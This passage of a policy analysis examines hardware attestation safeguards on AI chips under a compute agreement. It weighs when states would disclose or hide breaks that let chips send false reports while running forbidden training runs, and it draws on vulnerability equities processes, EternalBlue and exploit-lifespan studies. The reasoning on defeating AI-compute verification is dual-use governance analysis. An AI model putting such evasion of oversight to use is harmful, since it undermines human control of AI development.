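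If the checked state revealed a break to bargain for a higher limit, it would also have to persuade its rival that it had never used the break. It couldn't rely on its chips' past reports, because it would have just shown that those reports may be false. Unless someone kept independent records of power use or of the training runs, the rival may reasonably assume that the state had used the break, even if it hadn't.

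The state could avoid confessing by passing the method anonymously to a university researcher, who would publish it. That might discredit the safeguard, but the state could no longer offer to keep the break quiet in exchange for concessions.

Mahnken proposes that a government ask five things before revealing a capability:

- How much does the competitor care about it?
- How will the competitor's bureaucracy react?
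- How quickly can the competitor counter it?
- How much effort will that take?
- How soon can the revealing state take the next step?

Revealing a chip break would certainly get the rival's attention, but it is less likely to make the rival spend money, which is one of Mahnken's aims. The flawed chips belong to the state that revealed the flaw, and that state may have to replace them at its own expense before anyone trusts its reports again. The rival would face the same expense only under a mutual agreement in which both sides used similar chips.

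Mahnken also describes "divestitures", in which a state gets some final value from a capability that is becoming obsolete. This seems the most plausible reason to reveal a break during a working agreement. In the earlier calculations, constant hidden use could be worth almost seven years' gain, and few concessions would match that. But if the state is about to replace its chips with a model it cannot break, the method may give it only a few more months of hidden computing, and even a small concession would be worth more.

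Green and Long's argument therefore implies that revelation is likely in some circumstances, especially before an agreement takes effect or near the end of a break's useful life. It gives much less reason to expect revelation from a state that benefits from an agreement and expects its break to last.

### Why the state that finds out may say nothing

If the verifying state learns that the chips' reports are false, it may not announce this. Governments have often kept quiet about violations they detected, even though the purpose of verification is to expose cheating.

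Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), explain this as a "disclosure dilemma". A state that publishes its evidence gains an "incrimination benefit", because other countries can help punish the violator or force it to comply. It also incurs an "adaptation cost" if others use the evidence to avoid being caught. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders sent people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

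Disclosure can seriously harm the state that makes it, even when it achieves its aim. In 1962 the United States published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped unite other governments behind its demand that the missiles be removed. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson quote the CIA's complaint, in a memorandum from March 1963, that after these revelations the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

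In 1978 the US government had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but it kept them secret. American officials recognised in internal debates that publishing the evidence would help other countries to stop the programme and punish Pakistan.

Carnegie and Carson argue that the compromise of publishing a conclusion without its sources usually fails, because other governments have no details to check and know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome. The problem would be worse with chips. If an informer in the data centre has revealed the cheating, the verifying state can say only that the reports are false, while the checked state can point to 100,000 validly signed messages a day as evidence that they are true. To convince other governments, the verifying state may have to expose the informer or explain the break, and the explanation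 could teach other countries how to cheat.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data on the intelligence that states had given to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and statistically analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. As they expected, member states shared more intelligence as the IAEA became better at protecting it. They also found that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell as these protections improved.

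The increase in sharing is good evidence that governments had been withholding information relevant to compliance. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

A chip agreement could set up a similar body to examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its verdict. Without one, the verifying state would have to choose between staying silent and exposing its sources. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, says that sharing intelligence with verification organisations is risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control effectively.

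### Silence to protect the agreement

A government may keep quiet even when it has no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that it does so because publicizing one violation can cause others. Countries that feel threatened by the violator may break the rules to defend themselves. Others may conclude that cheating is common and carries little shame.

They model this as a game with three states, in which the enforcer sees whether state A has broken the rules but state B sees only what the enforcer publishes. The enforcer should expose a violation unless A would keep cheating despite the publicity and B would respond by cheating too.

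Carnegie and Carson then compared this prediction with 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents to establish what officials expected the violator and other countries to do. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990), officials thought that the violator would not give up and that other countries might follow. The United States concealed these five programmes but not the other eight.

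All 13 cases match the theory, although the silence about Pakistan had more than one possible cause, according to the study. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers judged both the officials' expectations and the government's response. The study also counts a violation as publicised if Washington told other governments or an international organisation in private, so the public may have known nothing about some of the programmes in that category.

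American intelligence predicted in 1961 that Israel would have a nuclear weapon by about 1967, and by 1969 Washington had concluded that it did. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, thought it impossible to make Israel give up the capability. Officials feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries as far away as Japan and Sweden might reconsider their restraint. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," Kissinger wrote in July 1969. That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret.

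Whether a verifying state would reason this way depends on how many countries have joined the chip agreement. If there are 20 members, exposing one member's cheating could prompt several others to start forbidden training runs. An agreement between two countries has no other members to prompt, and the verifying state is itself the country under threat. It might still keep quiet to protect its source, to press the checked state in private, or to begin its own forbidden run without provoking an open race. It could also compare the false reports with the truth to learn what the checked state most wanted to hide.

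### A rival suspects, a rival knows, the public knows

A government that discovers a break may keep the discovery to itself, so it matters who knows about the break and how sure they are. Years can pass between a rival suspecting a break and knowing about it, and again before the public finds out.

A rival *suspects* when it has reason to doubt the chips' reports but no evidence that would convince its own leaders. Unexplained power use or a surprisingly good model might be reason enough for doubt. In 1960, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned publicly about a possible Israeli nuclear arsenal, years before American officials concluded that one existed.

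Suspicion is a poor measure of discovery because honest states are suspected too. If 10 of 100 states are cheating, and half of the cheats and a tenth of the honest states are suspected, then only 5 of the 14 suspected states are cheating. Suspicion still matters to a cheat because it may lead to an inspection or a closer look at the chips.

A rival *knows* about a break when its government has evidence good enough to act on, even if it cannot explain how the break works. Israel had such evidence about a secret reactor in Syria by April 2007, when the head of the Mossad, its intelligence service, briefed the White House. Israel bombed the reactor that September, according to The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, so both governments had known about it for months before the attack.

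This is the discovery that matters most to the checked state, because its false reports no longer deceive the government they were meant for, even if the break still produces them perfectly. The checked state may not realise this. After Walker told the Soviets that the Americans could track their submarines, the United States took some time to work out what had happened. A cheating state could likewise keep sending false reports for years to a rival that had stopped believing them.

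The *public knows* when evidence of the cheating comes out through an official accusation, a leak or a historian's work in the archives. In 1970 the New York Times reported that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. Even then, Washington tried to keep the arsenal from becoming an established international fact. The public could still be unaware of the cheating after the flaw that a break depends on is published. If a university team finds the flaw, the manufacturer may repair it without anyone learning that a state had been using it.

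Historical evidence about secrets comes mostly from cases that eventually became public, which can make discovery look rarer than it is. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of learning about any given break. After ten years, it would have discovered roughly 40% of them. If it made only one in five of its discoveries public, outsiders would learn of roughly 8% of the breaks and might conclude that more than nine in ten go undiscovered for a decade.

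## Official rules on disclosing or keeping a flaw

An intelligence service that finds a break may have to satisfy its own government's rules before it can keep the break secret. The United States, Britain and China have published procedures for handling newly found flaws, which show what arguments the service would have to win and which exemptions it could use instead.

### The US process, step by step

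The US government created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software used by many websites, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had been exploiting it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed the process to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts this history. In it, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and did so internally.

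The current rules are in a public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). They favour disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that learns of the flaw decides whether it qualifies. It must be newly discovered and not publicly known, so it drops out if the manufacturer already knows about it.
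2. The agency sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
3. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
4. If an agency objects, the two sides try to settle the matter between themselves. If they fail, it goes to the Equities Review Board.
5. The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
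6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the manufacturer, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public or is repaired.

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and is responsible for any flaw another agency finds in a cryptographic function the NSA has approved. Attestation depends on cryptography, so the NSA, the country's main codebreaking agency, might be the first to receive a report of an attestation flaw.

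The board can also choose options between disclosure and silence. It can publish advice on protecting a system without describing the flaw, tell only selected organisations, limit how the government uses the flaw, or inform the manufacturer indirectly.

The charter lists questions for the agencies to consider but doesn't set how much each should count. To judge the defensive need, they ask how widely the product is used, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. To judge the value of keeping the flaw secret, they ask what it contributes to intelligence or military operations and whether the government could get the same results another way. They also consider how relations with companies and foreign governments would change if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft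 security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for such judgements, and that even manufacturers struggle to estimate the risk because they don't know everywhere their code has ended up.

Some flaws never reach the board because the government bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign partner that restricts their use. Sellers want such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so this exemption covers flaws that outsiders already know and may be spreading. Another exemption covers sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. An agency reports its exempt flaws to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. The process also excludes poor configuration and the misuse of a device's existing features, so some ways of fooling a safeguard could fall outside it.

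Apart from a duty to report to Congress, the process is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless someone gave a reason to disclose it.

### What the published count leaves out

The US government disclosed 39 flaws to manufacturers or the public in fiscal 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. This was the first such count the government had released, and no count for a later year appears to be public.

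The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the board considered, the number it kept, or the number that bypassed it. It also omits how long the government had held the ten older flaws and why it changed its mind. ODNI states that the intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 flaws manufacturers later repaired.

Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new cases, the board considered about 32 new flaws and kept about 3. At that rate, it would have needed more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released in 2023. So either it kept more flaws in earlier years or it had held some of the ten for a long time.

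Even if the 90% disclosure rate were reliable, it would be a poor guide to whether a state would disclose a flaw in a chip safeguard. A minor bug in an office printer counts the same as a way into a rival's data centres, and the board is most likely to keep secret the flaws with the greatest intelligence value.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some of them had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the exploit, which one official compared to "fishing with dynamite", was producing a great deal of intelligence.

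In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. Many of the computers' owners had not installed the patch. In June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue and caused billions of dollars in damage.

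The NSA therefore disclosed the flaw only once it had lost control of the exploit and could expect others to use it. A count like ODNI's would not distinguish this disclosure from one made on the day the agency found the flaw. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the public charter, released that November, to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak.

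A state whose tool for breaking chip safeguards leaked would find it harder than the NSA to disclose the flaw quietly. The NSA could warn Microsoft without revealing whom it had spied on, but a state whose chips were being checked would cast doubt on its own past reports by warning the manufacturer. It might prefer to stay silent and hope that nobody connected the leaked tool with its chips.

### The arguments for keeping and disclosing flaws

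Rob Joyce released the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator and had previously led the NSA's hacking unit. He defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Daniel had argued in 2014 that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or reveal even more dangerous flaws. He also thought a huge stockpile would be bad for national security, so he favoured weighing each flaw and keeping only some.

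Supporters of retention also point out that disclosure can do harm, because attackers study a fix to find the flaw, then use the flaw against people who haven't installed the fix. Many people hadn't installed the available fix when WannaCry spread in 2017.

On the other side, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. He complained that governments keep exploits they cannot guard, and that the public is harmed when they leak. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that keeping flaws secret leaves Americans "vulnerable to foreign hacks", and that the public can't tell how often the agencies that attack computers outvote the ones that defend them. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that AI has made disclosure more urgent because it finds flaws faster than people repair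 them. Her article, summarized in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for a coordinated national and international effort.

Much of this disagreement depends on how often others rediscover a flaw, because keeping secret a flaw that rivals are unlikely to find does the public little harm unless it leaks.

### Britain's rules and China's

GCHQ published Britain's equities process in 2018. The default is again to disclose, and the reviewers weigh whether a repair is possible, how much the intelligence agencies need the flaw, and how much risk it poses to users. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and disputed cases go to a board and then to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ responsible for defence. The most difficult cases can reach the foreign secretary. Reviewers reconsider every retained flaw at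 least once a year, and an independent commissioner oversees the process.

Britain gives the defenders a stronger position than the United States does, though the British defenders still work for the intelligence agency that wants to use the flaws. GCHQ exempts flaws that an ally has already put through a comparable review, and the United States has a similar exemption for foreign partners. One ally could therefore keep a chip flaw and share it with the other without the second country holding a full review.

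Since September 2021, China's rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers may tell the manufacturer, even a foreign one, but may not give unpublished details to anyone else abroad. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months, reportedly because an Alibaba engineer had found a serious flaw in the Log4j software and the company had told Log4j's developers without promptly telling the ministry.

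Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre. The centre's partners with access to them include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft noted in 2022 that hackers linked to the Chinese state were using more zero-days, and thought the new rules were a likely reason.

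This is good evidence that the intelligence service can see the reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them. The increase in zero-days could have other causes, such as more spending on hackers. Neither study traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

The two-day deadline could matter a great deal to a chip agreement, because a state could learn of a flaw without having to find it, from a manufacturer that was following the law. Suppose the rules apply to the maker of the chips in the earlier example, and someone reports a flaw that will take 90 days to repair. If the report reached China's intelligence service on the second day and its engineers needed a month to build an exploit, the state would have about 58 days to use it before the repair. Its 100,000 chips could finish the forbidden training run in 29 days.

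### A safeguard flaw under the US criteria

The American criteria apply differently to a hypothetical flaw in a chip's attestation depending on whether the United States is the state being checked or the state doing the verifying. In either role, they can lead it to keep the flaw secret.

| Question for the agencies | The checked state's service found the flaw | The verifying state's service found the flaw |
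|---|---|---|
| Who depends on the product? | Its AI companies and their cloud customers | The same groups, plus the officials who check the agreement |
| What is the flaw useful for? | Running forbidden work under false reports | Seeing what the other state's chips are doing |
| What would a repair do? | End the break | Make the reports more reliable, but close off the spying |
| Are there other ways to get the same result? | Smuggled chips or an undeclared data centre | Informers, inspections, or monitoring of power use |
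| What if the secret came out? | Accusations of cheating | Distrust of the manufacturer and its chips |

When the checked state's own intelligence service finds the flaw, disclosing it may do only a little for defense. If the exploit requires taking a chip apart in a laboratory, an ordinary remote criminal can't use it. Some cloud customers would still be at risk, because they rely on attestation to show that the cloud company isn't reading their data.

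The intelligence case for keeping a flaw is harder to fit to the charter, whose questions cover spying on others, attacking their systems and gathering evidence, but not cheating on an agreement. An agency could still call cheating a national security purpose, but it would have to explain this to a board that includes the State Department, which may have negotiated the agreement.

Presenting the plan to the board would also spread the secret. At the earlier illustrative leak risk of one in a thousand per person per year, telling 50 officials as well as the 20 people who found the flaw would cut the chance of keeping it secret for a year from 98% to 93%. A government that meant to cheat would therefore probably use the exemption for sensitive operations or not submit the flaw at all.

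The verifying state has reasons both to disclose a flaw and to keep it secret. Its officials rely on the chips' reports, and the same flaw may expose its own companies. But a flaw that lets an operator corrupt a chip's measurements may also let an outsider run hidden code beneath the operating system. If that code works remotely, the verifying state's intelligence service could watch the other side's training runs and perhaps copy its models, which would give it far more information than a report that a chip did nothing forbidden.

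Suppose that spying through the flaw is worth 3 units a year to the verifying state. The checked state has a 10% chance each year of finding the same flaw, and cheating with it would do the verifying state 40 units of harm. The expected harm from leaving the flaw open is then 4 units a year, which is more than the spying is worth, so the verifying state should disclose it. But if the spying would expose half of any such cheating in time to prevent the damage, the expected harm drops to 2 units a year and the verifying state does better to keep the flaw secret.

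This works only if the flaw allows remote access, since a foreign spy can't easily put a probe on the chip. The state being checked could also keep its most sensitive machines off outside networks, although this would interfere with any safeguard that has to send data over those networks.

If both services find the flaw and keep it secret, the manufacturer won't learn of it from them and may repeat it in its next chip. If the verifying state's service caught the other state cheating but kept quiet to protect its source, the verifying state's inspectors might keep accepting the reports because nobody had told them that their government knew how the reports could be falsified.

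A mutual agreement can give a government two motives to keep a flaw secret. If the two states use similar chips, either one could use the same flaw to cheat on the agreement and to spy on the other.

### China's accusation against Nvidia

A state has reason to distrust a rival's chips if it knows the rival might spy through a flaw in them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that the company's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

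Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied China's allegation in August 2025, writing that the company's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because any such feature would also give hackers a way in. China published no technical evidence. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, said he was sceptical because the announcement contained so little detail.

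The timing suggests a political motive, since American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May and China was encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips. But location tracking and remote shutdown, the two features the regulator complained about, are close to what some advocates of chip safeguards openly want. A state subject to such safeguards might call any feature like these a backdoor, whether or not it had a hidden purpose.

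Nvidia's denial covers only what Nvidia knows. If the NSA had found a flaw in the H20 and kept it secret, the agency could use it as a backdoor even though Nvidia had truthfully said it built none. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but China can't rule it out. Under the VEP, the American government would have no duty to tell Nvidia about the flaw if the board had voted to keep it secret.

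Suspicion of an American backdoor also gives a checked state a respectable reason to take the chips apart. One reader of Schneier on Security commented that anyone who believed the story would already be grinding and etching samples layer by layer to look for extra circuits. Engineers doing this may also discover how to defeat an American safeguard.

### The 2026 clearinghouse

The equities process deals with flaws one at a time, but AI models can find hundreds in a single product. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, would find and confirm software flaws, stop companies from duplicating one another's searches,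 and coordinate repairs.

The order also has the NSA's director decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This could give government agencies a head start in finding flaws. The order doesn't mention the VEP, so it's unclear which of those flaws would go to the review board.

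The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. At launch it was already collecting and confirming flaws, but its administrators were still building a system for sharing them without leaks. It depended on a 2015 information-sharing law that was due to expire in September, and a senior official warned that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

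Gold Eagle makes disclosure easier for a company or researcher that already wants a flaw repaired, but it does not make an intelligence service hand over a flaw it wants to keep. A foreign chip buyer might see a resemblance to China's reporting system, because in both cases a government with a large hacking programme receives details of unrepaired flaws. The important difference is that American companies can decline to take part.

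### The December 2026 cryptography warning

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and another government body that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this stayed secret for months and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The article mentions no vote by the equities board.

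On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (both documents quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the affected systems, and one cryptographer called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

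Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says all three companies had paused the research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for industry staff who do sensitive cryptography work, and a requirement that it see any significant codebreaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

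Warning the public while stopping the research makes sense if the aim is to protect people during the switch to new encryption, because users need time to move and publishing or improving the method would help attackers in the meantime. It makes equal sense if the aim is to read foreign messages that still use the weaker encryption. The NSA has both jobs, and its public actions so far fit either motive or a mixture of the two.

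Critics object to both the pause and the secrecy. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the US standards agency has named no algorithms. He understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy, and says everyone else must work from "breadcrumbs". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to decide who sees what, calling codebreaking research a "huge national security issue".

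This kind of partial disclosure is useful because people can act on it without knowing the flaw. The new encryption standards already exist and, according to the two companies, do not share the weaknesses. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves after the announcement. Without a replacement, the warning would have worried users without making them safer.

But rivals also learn from a partial disclosure that there is a weakness to find. The NSA's guidance was for operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, which may help outsiders guess where the weakness lies. A foreign laboratory that had considered the problem hopeless now knows that at least two American laboratories used AI to make progress on it.

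A verifying state that found a flaw in a chip safeguard could issue a similar warning, telling its own officials and allies to stop relying on a particular chip's attestations until a repair is ready. This would limit the damage from a break already in use. But it would also alert a checked state that had been complying honestly, and that state could look for the flaw in the thousands of these chips in its own buildings.

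## How long secret software exploits survive

A state that holds a break in reserve is betting that nobody else will find the flaw before a crisis. The best figures on this risk come from ordinary software. Two American research teams published quite different estimates in 2017, partly because they counted different things. Their data end in 2016 and 2017, before AI systems could search for flaws at scale, so the estimates are out of date.

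### RAND's 207 exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed the private records of an exploit-writing group they call BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its exploits are probably similar to those an intelligence service would hold. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

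Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching databases, mailing lists and blogs for any sign that someone else had found it. The analysts counted an exploit as dead if anyone had described the flaw in public, even as an ordinary bug.

By March 2016, 83 of the 207 exploits had become public. Outsiders had exposed 75 of them, and BUSBY had published the other eight, in some cases because it expected someone else to find the flaw soon. Another 66 were still secret. Thirteen more were in products that the maker no longer repairs, and Ablon and Bogart call these immortal. Programmers had unknowingly removed the flaws behind 21 others while rewriting code for other reasons. The analysts couldn't determine the status of the remaining 24.

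Averaging the lifespans of only the exposed exploits would underestimate how long exploits last, because it would leave out those that were still secret. The study therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that also includes patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It covered the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or exposed by outsiders. It measured each exploit's lifespan from when BUSBY found the flaw, which may have been many years after a programmer made the mistake.

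In the study's yearly figures, 26 of the 127 exploits died in their first year, and five more dropped out because the study ended before they were a year old. If those five count as present for half the year, the death rate was 26 / 124.5, or 21%, and 79% survived. Of the 96 that began a second year, ten died and seven dropped out, a death rate of 11% by the same method. Multiplying 79% by 89% gives a 71% chance of surviving two years.

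The study found that a quarter of exploits died within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.53 years. The last figure is shaky because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years, and the death of one of them brought the estimated share surviving below a quarter.

Some exploits were still alive at the end, so the curve never reached zero and Ablon and Bogart had to estimate the average life with a model. They assumed that the risk of death was the same at every age and estimated it at 0.145 a year, which gives an average life of 1 / 0.145, or 6.9 years. The margin of error runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years. This range applies only to the average, and individual lives vary far more, although in their summary they present it as the likely life of any given exploit.

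### Two yearly rates from the same records

The study also found that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of exploits within a year. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, took this as a sign that the US equities process might be working well even if it disclosed very little. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, David Aitel, a former NSA security researcher, agreed that the evidence did not support the idea that slow disclosure puts everyone at serious risk.

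But 5.7% a year doesn't fit an average life of 6.9 years. The *yearly discovery rate* is the chance that a secret still intact at the start of a year comes out during it. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a risk of 0.145 a year, which gives a yearly discovery rate of 13.5%. If the rate were 5.76%, the study's more exact figure, the average exploit would last almost 17 years. Over a ten-year agreement, 55% of exploits would stay secret at the lower rate and only 23% at the higher one.

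Most of the gap comes from what each calculation counts as the stockpile. The 13.5% applies to exploits that were either alive or exposed. The 5.76% is a share of a wider collection of 192, which also includes flaws in abandoned products, flaws that programmers had already removed, and flaws of unknown status. In the median year, only about 48% of that collection consisted of ordinary living exploits. Dividing the 5.76% by the living and newly dead exploits alone raises it to roughly 11%. (This is only approximate, because medians for different groups do not have to come from the same year.)

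The lower figure is also a median across years, so a few unusual years hardly affect it. When Ablon and Bogart used 90-day periods instead, the median fell to 0.87%, and with 30-day periods it fell to zero, even though people were certainly finding flaws. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%. Ablon and Bogart warn that anyone can support a high or a low rate by choosing the period.

By the yearly figures, about 21% of exploits died in their first year but only about 11% of the survivors died in each later year, possibly because the easiest flaws are found first. The sample is too small to rule out a constant risk, but a stockpile of old exploits would probably lose fewer each year than a stockpile of new ones.

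For a state with one working break, 13.5% is the better starting point, because the state wants to know about that break, not about a collection that includes ones that no longer work. Using this figure makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier crisis example with a stealth of 0.8, lowering persistence from 0.95 to 0.865 reduces the value of holding the break from 12.6 units to 8.8. Constant use is worth 10.4, so the state does better to cheat from the start.

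### Flaws that two people reported

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records of reported flaws. They collected 2,679 flaws in four open-source products, whose code anyone can read, and counted how many had been reported by more than one finder. For the first three products in the table, they used only flaws with the two highest severity ratings. OpenSSL is the encryption software that contained Heartbleed.

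| Product | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

People have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so the records can show a second finder only between the first report and the repair. Someone connected with OpenSSL told the team that this period could be as short as seven days. The records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Both problems make the recorded rate of rediscovery lower than the true rate.

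For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat finds came within a month of the first report. After three months, a second finder had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, whereas RAND's 90-day figure was below 1%. Herr and colleagues called the gap striking, but it is smaller if one uses RAND's survival data, in which 21% of new exploits are lost in a year, or nearly 6% a quarter.

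The two studies' figures, 12.7% and 13.5%, are close, but this doesn't show that the studies agree, because the figures measure different things. The first is the share of flaws that were found twice before being repaired, and the second is a yearly risk that continues for as long as the flaw stays secret. There is no simple way to convert one into the other.

The Harvard team's method also drew criticism, some of which the team accepted. In the same month that the first version appeared, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the Chrome database, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, and others were repeat reports from one person. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA, which had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government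 was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They accepted that nobody outside the agencies knew enough about the government's flaws to say this.

The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, but the rate still depended on judgement. The Chrome rate was 6.2% in slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues for the Black Hat security conference, and 10.8% in the final paper, after another round of checking. The Firefox rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0%.

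Even the corrected data contain many flaws that people found by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program random or malformed input until it crashes. Two people who run similar fuzzers on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. Others may be much less likely to find a flaw that an intelligence service found through months of careful reading. Herr and colleagues reply that criminals can also use a publicly available fuzzer, so these are real rediscoveries. That is a fair answer about the risk to the public, but it doesn't show that a service's best exploits are rediscovered at the same rate. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders for finding flaws, suggest that the most serious flaws are rediscovered less often, with a rate of 16.9% in its most severe category and 28.1% in the next.

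The exploits in RAND's study are closer to what a spy would use, but outsiders can't check them. The security company Flashpoint complained about this and said that many people who collect data on flaws had the impression that rediscovery wasn't so rare.

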